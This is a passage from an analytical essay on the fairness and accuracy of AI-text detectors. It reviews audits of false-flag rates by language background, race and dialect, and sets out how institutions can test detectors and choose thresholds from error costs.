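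Stowe and colleagues found that race and gender had little effect in their main regression, but they revised that conclusion after dividing the essays into 16 subgroups, one for each combination of the four characteristics. Seven detectors flagged essays by non-white English language learners (ELLs) significantly more often than the remaining essays, but only one detector flagged essays by white ELLs significantly more often.

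The samples are too unequal for this to show that being non-white makes the problem worse. Non-white ELLs wrote 9,443 of the essays and white ELLs wrote 1,221, and each set is split into four by gender and income. The researchers also used a very strict significance test to allow for the many comparisons. If a detector flagged 10% of essays overall, a typical white ELL subgroup, with about 300 essays, would have to differ by about 7 points to count as significant, while a typical non-white one, with about 2,400, would have to differ by only 2.5. The paper reports only the significant differences, so readers cannot check whether the gaps for white learners were smaller or just harder to detect.

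Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, and less likely to flag essays by Black students. Desklib's results in BAID follow the same order, with human recall of 0.82 for Asian and Pacific Islander students, 0.86 for white students and 0.87 for Black students. The largest gap was for American Indian and Alaska Native students, for whom Desklib's human recall was 0.65. That figure is based on only 184 essays, but the 21-point difference from white students is too large to be due to chance. Stowe and colleagues had 208 essays from this group and found a non-significant difference of 0.04 in the same direction for Desklib. The gap should be tested on a much larger sample.

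Economic disadvantage accounts for five of the 12 meaningful effects, more than any other characteristic. Three detectors, all versions of BiScope, were more likely to flag better-off students, while Ghostbuster and E5 were more likely to flag poorer ones.

Auditing a detector by race can also give different results from auditing it by dialect. In BAID's school essays, Desklib treated Black and white students almost identically. In BAID's short online posts, it wrongly flagged 80% of texts in African American English and 65% of those in standard American English. An audit of formal essays by race would therefore miss a problem that appears when people write in dialect. Both rates are too high for Desklib to be usable on such short texts at its default threshold, so the 15-point gap is a poor guide to how a better detector would behave.

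Stowe and colleagues also tested whether people have the same biases. Three professionals with experience in detecting deepfakes each judged between 231 and 318 texts, about half of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their accuracy was 49%, 45% and 53%, no better than guessing, and none showed a significant bias by gender, race, ELL status or income. This is weak evidence that human judgement is fairer, because each annotator saw so few human-written texts that a gap between two equal-sized groups had to be roughly 20 percentage points to be significant. One annotator flagged better-off students 18 percentage points more often, but the difference was not significant.

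### AI text that detectors miss

BAID is unusual in also reporting AI recall by group. In its results, Desklib's AI recall is above 0.97 across subgroups for the student essays and political articles, but much lower for blogs and informal writing. The lower figures contradict a statement by Basu and colleagues, in an appendix, that recall stays above 0.97 across subgroups. The table converts BAID's results to percentages.

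| Texts in BAID | Human texts wrongly flagged by Desklib | AI texts flagged by Desklib |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, ELLs | 23% | 99% |
| Essays, other students | 15% | 99% |
| Blogs, teenagers | 8% | 49% |
| Blogs, people in their 40s | 20% | 62% |
| Standard American English posts | 65% | 88% |
| African American English posts | 80% | 66% |
| Singaporean English messages | 74% | 67% |
| Gen Z style | 88% | 40% |

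Like group B in the numerical example, the teenagers' blogs had fewer false flags and more missed AI text than the blogs of people in their forties. Fitting bell curves to the rates gives a separation of about 1.4 for the teenagers and 1.1 for people in their forties, so Desklib was slightly better at telling the teenagers' human and AI texts apart.

The problem is worse in the last three rows, where Desklib flagged human texts more often than AI texts. A misplaced threshold cannot cause this by itself, so the detector's ranking must be backwards around that threshold.

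Basu and colleagues removed hashtags, emojis and links from the AI versions and told the AI to write its Gen Z texts without punctuation, which may partly explain the result. The detector may be responding to these differences as much as to who wrote the text. The texts are also very short.

BAID gives Desklib's AI recall as 0.40 for texts in Gen Z style and 0.98 for the matching texts in standard English. But the results on human texts in standard English imply an AI recall of about 0.62, so the two sets of results cannot both be right. Desklib missed more of the Gen Z texts on either figure, but the gap could be anywhere from 22 to 58 points.

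Basu and colleagues warn that these AI texts only imitate the groups, and so cannot show bias against real people. This is clearly right for false flags, which depend on what people write themselves. Imitations are more relevant to missed AI text, since some people do ask a chatbot to write in their own voice, but BAID has no data on how many do so or how they word the request. Its AI versions also had to stay close in meaning to the human originals, which makes them more like heavily edited human writing than text written from scratch. The results show that asking for an informal voice can help AI text get past a detector, but not how much AI text young people or speakers of African American English get past one.

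### Audits that found no gap, or the opposite one

Li and Wan found that accuracy varied with the writer's language proficiency, but seven of their ten detectors were least accurate for native speakers rather than learners. The writer's sex had no significant effect in their main analysis.

Although 92% of the texts in the collection are AI-written, the accuracy figures must give human and AI texts equal weight, because one detector that caught almost no AI text still has an accuracy of about 48%. Half of each figure therefore depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human text, so this finding is not only about missed AI text.

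We can estimate some false positive rates that the paper does not report by group from its accuracy figures. Within each group, Binoculars reaches the same maximum accuracy on text from several AI models: 99.0% for the least proficient learners and 87.5% for native speakers. At that maximum it presumably caught every AI text, so the remaining errors are false positives. Because only half of the texts are human, the false positive rate is twice the error rate, or about 2% for the least proficient learners and 25% for native speakers.

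| Writer's level of English | Binoculars' highest accuracy | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (elementary) | 99.0% | 2% |
| B1, lower half | 98.1% | 4% |
| B1, upper half | 97.4% | 5% |
| B2 (upper intermediate) | 96.1% | 8% |
| Native speaker | 87.5% | 25% |

These rates average 4.9% across all 2,569 writers. Li and Wan set the thresholds to give 5%, so the calculation is very likely right.

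On these essays, Binoculars was about 12 times as likely to wrongly flag a native speaker as an elementary learner, the reverse of the 2023 result. The sample had only 73 native speakers, with two essays each, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. It fits the observation by Al Ali and colleagues that learners' mistakes make their writing less predictable. The order of the groups also matches Smirnov's typicality account, although Binoculars showed no bias against formal writing in Smirnov's own tests. A global threshold can therefore produce the intended 5% false positive rate overall while the rates for different groups are very far apart.

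ETS, which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions, found no evidence that its best detector was biased against non-native speakers in a setting that it controls. Jiang and colleagues collected 10,000 essays by test-takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, on 50 GRE writing tasks, and trained detectors on measures of language use and perplexity. The best one was almost 100% accurate on essays kept out of training. Hao, who took part in the study, cites it as evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased.

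It supports that claim, but under unusually favourable conditions. The training essays came from the same test and population, including non-native writers, as the essays the detector would judge. A detector that makes almost no errors also leaves little room for a gap in error rates between groups. A school that uses an off-the-shelf product and sets a new assignment every week has neither advantage.

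Detectors can also become less accurate as new language models are released. Hao later trained detectors on GRE essays from one OpenAI model at a time and tested them on essays from the others. Detectors trained on most of the earlier models generally struggled with GPT-5 and o4-mini, and training on essays from all the models fixed this. The test used 100 human essays and did not compare native and non-native writers, so it cannot show whether the fairness result holds after this retraining. Hao warns that detectors may have unequal error rates for demographic groups, second-language writers and people with atypical styles.

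Turnitin, which sells its detector to schools and universities, reports a similar result from its own evaluation. It found no significant bias against writers whose first language is not English in documents that met its 300-word minimum. This result only rules out gaps larger than the test could detect, so a customer should ask for both groups' false positive rates and their margins of error. The result may not apply to shorter texts, such as a 150-word answer.

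### The 2026 dispute over commercial detectors

In 2026 the argument spread from students to authors, after accusations of AI use cost some of them book deals. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, notes that these authors shared a race and that many people online concluded the detectors were racist. Later accusations concerned Thélyson Orélien, a Black author nominated for the Goncourt Prize, and Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the Zimbabwean winner of the 2026 Caine Prize. The commercial detector Pangram flagged Orélien's book as 100% AI-generated, but a detector result does not establish that either writer used AI.

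Chakrabarty, a researcher who studies AI's effect on literature, argues that the best current detectors are not racially biased, and says he knows of no research showing that they are. He considers the 2023 finding about non-native writers obsolete. He adds that a racially biased detector would flag most African books, and he expects that Pangram would not flag the work of leading Black writers. He also ran Pangram on two stories that Kundizeza wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it classified both as fully human.

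The test of the older stories is the most useful evidence in this case. If Kundizeza's background or variety of English had triggered the flag, Pangram would probably have flagged those stories too. But two stories are a small sample, and a writer's style can change over several years. Older published work may also be easier for a classifier to identify correctly if its developers trained it on similar texts as examples of human writing.

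The argument about African books relies on much too weak a test. Group C in the numerical example has a false positive rate of 3.4%, more than three times that of the reference group, yet a set of 20 honestly written books from group C would have a 50% chance of producing no false flags. A detector could easily be seriously biased and still pass a long list of African novels. Chakrabarty also says, mistakenly, that GPTZero did not exist in 2023. Hao's reference list records a visit to its website in February of that year.

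Chakrabarty finds it very hard to believe that a person wrote a text entirely alone if Pangram labels it 100% AI-generated. But that figure may be the share of the text flagged, not the detector's confidence. The parts of a book also aren't independent evidence, because an author's style that triggers a false flag in one chapter may well do so in the next.

The case against detectors rests mainly on individual experience. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, whose writing sample several detectors flagged. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes she lost the job because of the result, while the client says the reasons were experience and fit. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas so that her writing looks more human. The Authors Guild, which represents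 writers, has compared the atmosphere around detectors to a witch hunt. Pangram's chief executive accepts that its detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

These accounts show why false flags matter, but they cannot show that a detector wrongly flags one group at a higher rate. A list of falsely accused authors could not show this either, because it depends on whose books people choose to check as well as on the detector's errors. If readers were quicker to suspect Black authors, those authors would face more false accusations even if the detector's error rates were the same for everyone.

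Comparing false positive rates on similar human texts by different groups would settle the question, but few such comparisons exist for commercial products. BAID and the study by Stowe and colleagues did not include Pangram or GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors across genres, but did not compare results by the writer's background. NPR describes a June 2026 study of four widely used detectors, in which Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. These results show good recall of AI text, but they don't measure differences between groups. Even if none of the study's 40 human papers had been falsely flagged, the true false positive rate could have been as high as about 7%.

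The available independent evidence concerns language and gives some reason for concern. Every essay from the 2023 experiment that Plagramme falsely flagged was by a language learner, and the open version of Pangram, which is not the commercial product, did worse on bilingual web pages than on English-only ones. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds*, an audit in the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* found that tools such as GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT flagged non-native authors' abstracts more often.

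In that audit, the tool with the best overall accuracy also had the greatest bias, which counts against the assumption in Chakrabarty's argument that detectors become fairer as they improve. Stowe and colleagues found the opposite tendency across their 16 systems. The better a detector separated human from AI text, the less well the regression predicted its errors (a correlation of −0.49). But with only 16 systems, a correlation of that size could just about be chance. The regression also included text length and perplexity, so a detector whose errors depended only on length would look biased on this measure.

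## How to test a detector on the people it will judge

A school or employer will rarely find the error rates it needs already measured, and results on other texts are a poor substitute. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) tested 15 versions of six free detectors on seven standard test sets. Every version came close to guessing on at least one set, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 or less, yet all but one reached at least 0.82 on their best set. A vendor could therefore make most of these detectors look good or bad by choosing the test set.

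The alternative is a local test. The institution collects human texts, generates AI texts, fixes the threshold and only then runs the detector.

### Human texts of certain origin

A false positive rate means little unless the auditor is sure that people wrote the texts labeled human. Texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or under supervision qualify. Recent unsupervised work doesn't, even if a journal published it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram on research abstracts. It flagged none of the 306 from 2013–2015 but 15% of the 336 from 2023–2025. In the later group, it flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. The researchers conclude that detectors behave unevenly across fields. That may be right, but the rates would also differ this way if theologians used AI more than chemists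 did.

An institution's own archive is often the best source of test essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Because the essay questions had barely changed, the researchers could measure false positives on the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, although the last deadline fell one day after its release. GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged 0.8% of those applicants. Developers are also unlikely to have trained a detector on private essays, but may have trained it on published abstracts.

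Archives go out of date as assignments and applicants change, and supervised work tends to be shorter and less polished than work done at home, so using both is safer. The institution must also check that privacy law allows it to send the texts to a vendor.

In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, each applicant wrote at least five essays, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants, depending on the year. If a single flag can harm a person, an audit should report the rate per person. Isley and colleagues also removed headers, essay questions and formatting codes before their analysis, which changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An auditor should therefore submit texts in the form the detector will receive in practice, and give the human and AI texts the same formatting.

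### AI texts that resemble real use

The AI texts should come from models that people use now. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one new Meta model, but only 3.8% of those by the next.

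Commercial detectors can also miss much more text from some models than from others. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, with no clear trend by release date. An average over models would hide this difference, so an audit should report AI recall for each model. It should also report it for each group or subject, because Pangram missed 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

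These results soon go out of date. Pangram retired the tested version on September 30, 2026, just after the experiment. An audit should record the detector's version, and the institution should repeat the audit when the detector or the popular AI models change. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing a new model's word frequencies with those of older models as an early warning. The more two models' vocabularies differed, the less often a detector trained on one detected rewrites by the other (a rank correlation of −0.85).

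A detector's error rate depends on what the AI was asked to do as well as on which model was used. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram missed 3% of the recent abstracts that an AI wrote from the full article, but 20% of those where the AI only reworked the existing abstract. It missed nearly all the abstracts that had been put through a commercial "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI text. An anonymous survey can show which of these methods students or applicants use. For school essays, testers could follow Stowe and colleagues, who gave Claude the opening words of a real essay and asked it to continue in the style of a student, with some spelling mistakes.

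### A threshold fixed in advance

The auditor should write down the threshold before seeing any results, because a threshold chosen afterwards can favour almost any product. In tests by Stowe and Patil, Binoculars ranked 11th out of 15 on average for AI recall when every threshold was set at 0.5. When they instead tuned each threshold to make the two error rates equal, it came first on all seven test sets, but its average rank for precision fell from about third to twelfth. An auditor who tunes a threshold should do so on a separate set of texts, as Stowe and Patil did.

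In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li recommend comparing detectors by their AI recall at the same false positive rate. This is a fair way to choose between products if the false positive rate is measured on the institution's own human texts. Some products give labels such as "mixed" instead of a usable score, so the auditor must decide in advance which labels count as a flag.

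### How many texts each group needs

For each group, the report should give the number of human texts, the number flagged and a 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate. It should also give the corresponding figures for AI texts. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, for example, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, which gives an interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

If a detector flags none of n human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With 100 texts, that is about 3%. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, so the upper limit on its rate is about 1%, but only 74 of them were in theology, so the limit for that subject is 4%.

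Comparing two groups takes more texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The table applies this to rates of 1% and 3%, and to the three groups in the numerical example.

| Difference to detect | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| False positive rates of 1% and 3% | 770 human |
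| Reference group and group C: false positive rates of 1% and 3.4% | 580 human |
| Reference group and group B: false positive rates of 1% and 0.2% | 1,460 human |
| Reference group and group B or C: AI recall of 75% and 57% | 105 AI |

Human texts are the bottleneck. An audit needs far more of them, and it cannot generate them on demand.

An institution can also use human-written texts to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 1%, it needs at least log(0.05) ÷ log(0.99) texts, which rounds up to 299, according to the formula in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). It then places the threshold just above the highest of the 299 scores. The true rate exceeds 1% only if the sample contains none of the top 1% of human scores, which has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. With fewer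 texts, even the highest score is too low a threshold to give this guarantee, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that any lower threshold would also fail.

The guarantee reduces AI recall. In the reference group, the highest of 299 human scores would typically be about 2.83, and a threshold there would catch 57% of AI texts instead of 75%. With 1,000 human texts, the institution could set a threshold that flags four of them and keep the same guarantee, and AI recall would be about 66%. These calculations assume a random sample of independent texts. Three hundred essays by 60 students provide less information than 300 essays by 300 students.

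### Small groups and combinations of groups

Many groups are too small for these tests. The public collection of American school essays has only 208 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students. If the false positive rate for other students were 1%, an unbiased detector would flag about two of the 208. An auditor would need at least six flags to find a significant difference, and a detector with a true rate of 3% for this group would produce that many only about 60% of the time. Even if the detector flagged none of the essays, the true rate could be 1.4%. Setting the threshold above all 208 scores would give only 88% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

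Stowe and colleagues rightly say that their lack of significant results for this group is not evidence of fairness. Merging the group into a larger "non-white" category would narrow the interval, but the result would mostly describe other students. Collecting more essays from earlier years or from several schools is better. If no more essays are available, the auditor should publish the wide interval and say that the detector is untested for this group.

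In their admissions study, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero's false positive rate differed for international applicants. Judging by the published standard errors, the earlier admissions cycles had roughly 4,000 applicants, of whom GPTZero flagged about 30. If the two groups were similar in size, 30 flags would probably be enough to detect a threefold difference but could easily be too few to detect a twofold one.

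After testing single groups, the auditor should check combinations of them, because a problem may affect only, say, language learners from poorer families. If a detector were equally accurate for all 16 of the subgroups that Stowe and colleagues compared, 16 independent tests would still have a 56% chance of producing at least one statistically significant gap. A stricter test corrects for this, but it needs about 1,400 texts per group, instead of 770, to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one. Few institutions have that many texts. Those with fewer can choose the few combinations that worry them most before the test, and treat gaps in any others as leads to check on new texts.

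### Which differences to control for

Groups in a sample can differ in text length, topic, school grade, formality and use of grammar tools, any of which can affect a detector's score. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* that detectors misclassified easy-to-read texts especially often. If the language learners in a sample are mostly in sixth grade and the other students mostly in twelfth, the gap in error rates may come from age. The simplest remedy is to compare students in the same grade who had the same assignment. To check the effect of grammar tools, the auditor can run each text through the detector before and after correction, much as Park and colleagues did with professional editing.

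Controlling for too much is also a mistake. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A statistical analysis that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the apparent racial gap and hidden the harm the requirement caused.

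Differences in text length can also give groups unequal false positive rates. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of short answers and 0.5% of long ones, whoever writes them. If 10% of the reference group's answers are short and 65% of group C's are, the false positive rate is about 1% for the reference group and 3.4% for group C. Controlling for length makes the gap disappear, but group C's honest writers are still falsely flagged more than three times as often.

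The auditor should remove differences between groups that come from how the sample was put together, such as a mismatch in grades, but keep those that will also be present when the detector is used. A second analysis that controls for the remaining differences may suggest a remedy, such as a minimum text length.

### Writing that is part human and part AI

So far every text has been either human or AI, but much real writing is a mixture. When Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of the 2013–2015 abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results. If these count as AI texts, its AI recall is 64%. If they count as human texts, because a person wrote the original, its *false positive rate* is 64%. (The instructions asked for rewriting, so this is not the rate for spelling or grammar correction.)

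A detector's error rate depends on what the institution forbids. Detectors make far more errors when judging whether AI contributed anything than when judging whether it wrote most of the text. In the last admissions cycle before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI for 0.5% of applicants. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels, the figure rose to 11.9%. Some of these applicants may have used older grammar or translation software, but a school that treated "mixed" as proof of chatbot use would have wrongly accused them all.

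A third category does not remove the difficulty. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier recognised 89% of AI-generated texts but labelled 32% of AI-edited texts as human and 5.5% as AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) notes that existing three-way detectors label or score the whole text and do not measure how much AI contributed to each part.

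Auditors can avoid the problem by reporting a separate flag rate for each way of writing: unaided, corrected by a grammar tool, rewritten by AI from a person's draft, and written entirely by AI. A flag is then an error if the institution's rules allow that way of writing. The institution should decide what it allows before the test, for the same reason that it fixes the threshold beforehand.

### Signs of a bad audit

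A buyer who is offered someone else's audit should be wary if:

- It reports only accuracy. If 5% of submissions are AI-written, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The F1 score can mislead in the opposite direction: if 90% of the test texts are AI-written, flagging everything scores 0.95. On one test set, Stowe and Patil found that flagging everything beat many real detectors on F1.
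- It gives one pooled rate. One version of ZipPy correctly passed 75% of human texts on average across three collections in the same study. The average combined 95% of short stories and 96% of Twitter profiles with only 34% of school essays. (The paper's prose says that ZipPy failed on the Twitter profiles, but its results table and BAID both point to the essays.)
- The AI texts come from old models, or the audit does not name the models.
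- It does not state the threshold, or the auditor chose it after seeing the results.
- It reports "recall" without saying whether this means human or AI texts. The version of BiScope trained on essays recognised almost 100% of the human texts in those three collections, but only 26% of AI texts in the main test sets. None of the systems that Stowe and Patil tested exceeded 80% on both measures.

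## How to choose a threshold from the costs of the two errors

An audit shows a detector's error rates at each threshold. To choose a threshold, an institution also needs to know how much worse a false flag is than a missed AI text, and how common AI text is among its submissions.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a text is AI-written, c_FP the cost of a false flag and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore worthwhile only if

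p ≥ c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation of the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, a text should be flagged only when the probability that it is AI-written is at least 0.5. If a false flag is 99 times as bad as a miss, the required probability is 0.99. The institution has to decide how many missed AI texts would be as bad as one false flag, but it doesn't have to put a price on either error, because only the ratio matters.

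The cost of an error is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same text. Elkan uses a public dataset on bank loans to show how easily people get this wrong. Its cost table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. A school would make a similar mistake if it counted the time spent investigating a flag only when the student turned out to be innocent. It spends that time on guilty students too, which reduces the benefit of catching them.

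### Why a score of 0.99 may not be enough

The rule needs scores that are real probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, points out that scores that only rank cases are not enough. A detector's scores are calibrated if, for example, 99% of the texts that score 0.99 are AI-written. Detectors are often poorly calibrated, particularly on unfamiliar human writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a detector for mathematical papers, reports that a text-based detector was over-confident on such writing and that the new detector reduces this over-confidence.

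Even perfect calibration holds only for one base rate. If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts, the odds it gives have to be multiplied by the odds of AI writing where it is used:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)].

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If 10% of submissions are AI-written, the odds fall to 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If 1% are AI-written, the probability is 50%. With a base rate of 10%, an institution that wanted 99% certainty would need a score of about 0.999.

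A school or employer can choose a threshold without taking the detector's scores at face value. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to calculate the total cost of the errors at every possible threshold on a set of test texts and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The test texts must be weighted so that the share written by AI matches the share expected in practice.

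### What a flag means in each group

Suppose each group in the numerical example submits 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are AI-written, and the global threshold stays at 2.33.

| | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 750 | 90 | 89% |
| Group B | 567 | 21 | 96% |
| Group C | 567 | 302 | 65% |

About one in nine flagged writers in the reference group is innocent, compared with more than one in three in group C. A teacher who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will be wrong about flagged writers in group C much more often.

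Groups may also differ in how much they use AI. In the last admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If a third of group C's texts were AI-written, flags on its texts would be as precise as flags on the reference group's texts when 10% of those are AI-written. But group C's honest writers would still face a 3.4% chance of a false flag.

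An institution can estimate its base rate from the share of texts that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (AI recall − false positive rate).

In the reference group, the detector flags 840 of 10,000 texts, so the estimated share of AI-written texts is (0.084 − 0.01) ÷ (0.75 − 0.01), or 10%. This estimate needs regular updating. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged 9% of essays in 2023 and 29% in 2025.

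### The rule as a slope on the ROC curve

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per text as

base rate × (1 − AI recall) × c_FN + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × c_FP.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the gain in AI recall, divided by the rise in the false positive rate, is greater than

(c_FP ÷ c_FN) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate.

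The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals this number. With a base rate of 10%, the slope is 9 if the errors are equally costly and 891 if a false flag is 99 times as costly. The next table gives the best thresholds for the reference group, again for 10,000 texts.

| Cost of a false flag, in misses | Required probability | Best threshold | AI texts flagged, of 1,000 | Human texts flagged, of 9,000 |
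|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.23 | 779 | 115 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.00 | 500 | 12 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 3.76 | 222 | 1 |

The vendor's threshold of 2.33 is close to the one in the first row. It would be the best choice only if a false flag were about 1.3 times as bad as a miss, even though its 1% false positive rate sounds strict and 89% of its flags are correct. The 89% is an average over all flagged texts, many of which score far above the threshold. A text that scores exactly 2.33 has only a 57% chance of being AI-written if it comes from the reference group, and 37% if it comes from group C. The cost rule applies to these borderline texts, so high overall precision does not show that a threshold is strict enough.

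These figures depend on the example's bell curves, so an institution should find its own trade-off from test texts.

### Default, cap or cost ratio

Keeping the vendor's default threshold is easiest, but it means accepting the vendor's view of the costs. Jabarian and Imas note that commercial vendors do not disclose their detectors' optimised thresholds to API users. Vendors may also have different priorities. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, describes minimising false positives as one of the most important parts of Pangram's work. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors at a threshold of 0.5 and found that OriginalityAI tended to label text as AI-written, which raised both its AI recall and its false positive rate.

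Choosing which labels count as a flag has the same effect as moving the threshold. When Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI" labels on the essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's false positive rate was at most 0.3%. It rose to between 1.0% and 1.6% when they counted every "AI" or "mixed" label.

A more deliberate method is to cap false positives. The institution decides the highest false positive rate it will accept, then uses the lowest threshold that stays within that cap on a set of human texts. This gives the highest AI recall possible under the cap. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas, did this with 80,000 human documents in eight formats. Its developers set a threshold only where they expected at least 25 false positives. With 10,000 documents in each format, the lowest cap they could use for a single format was 0.25%.

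The third option is to state a cost ratio and calculate the threshold from it, as in the table above. This makes the value judgement explicit, but it requires a base rate and a ratio that people may never agree on. It also makes an honest writer's risk of a false flag depend on how many other people use AI. If a false flag is 10 times as bad as a miss and the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, the best threshold for the reference group falls from 3.00 to 2.27, and an honest writer's risk rises from 0.14% to 1.2%. A cap avoids this, so I think it is the better main rule wherever a flag can lead to an accusation.

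A cap on the false positive rate still implies a cost ratio, which is worth calculating as a check. In the reference group, a 0.5% cap gives a threshold of 2.58 and AI recall of 66%. If 50% of texts are AI-written, this threshold is the best choice when a false flag is 25 times as bad as a miss, but if only 10% are, it is the best choice when a false flag is 2.8 times as bad. In the second case, an institution that considers a false flag much more than 2.8 times as bad as a miss should choose a stricter cap or not act on the flag alone.

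### Which detectors still work under a strict cap

Jabarian and Imas ran the main test of this approach in 2025. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models each produced a matching set. The researchers then adjusted the thresholds of Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and the free RoBERTa detector to meet a series of caps. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed, from the easiest AI model to detect to the hardest.

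| Detector | 0.5% cap | 1% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

Pangram was the only detector that worked well when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. OriginalityAI still caught most AI text at that cap, but missed 23% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The second-best detector depends on the cap. On Claude Opus 4's text, OriginalityAI did better than GPTZero at 0.5%, worse at 1% and better at 5%. A buyer should therefore choose the cap before comparing products.

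GPTZero's total failure at the 0.5% cap is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.71% as the threshold rose to 0.9, so the 14 or so human passages it wrongly flagged probably had the highest possible score, as most AI texts did. If so, no threshold could exclude them without excluding nearly everything. The cap allowed nine false flags, few enough for chance to matter a great deal. The 95% confidence interval for GPTZero's rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so its true rate on such texts could be below the cap.

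The test also makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds and measured the errors on the same passages. At the threshold set for the 0.5% cap, Pangram flagged about ten human passages. It could have flagged at most four for us to be 95% confident that its true false positive rate was no higher than 0.5%. Half the passages were from novels, and none were student essays or cover letters.

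Short texts and disguised AI texts were harder to classify. On restaurant reviews under 50 words, the false positive rate was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, although there were few such passages. When the researchers ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a humanizer, Pangram missed at most 5% of them for any combination of genre and AI model, while OriginalityAI missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

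Later tests support Pangram's low false positive rate and are more favorable to GPTZero. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, neither detector flagged any of 495 human passages at its default setting, while OriginalityAI flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark. These samples are too small to confirm a 0.5% cap, since even zero flags in 495 texts leaves an upper limit of 0.6%. The admissions study is more informative. GPTZero's high-confidence label flagged under 0.5% of essays from before ChatGPT, but at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. So GPTZero can be useful under a strict cap, at least on those essays and with its confidence labels.

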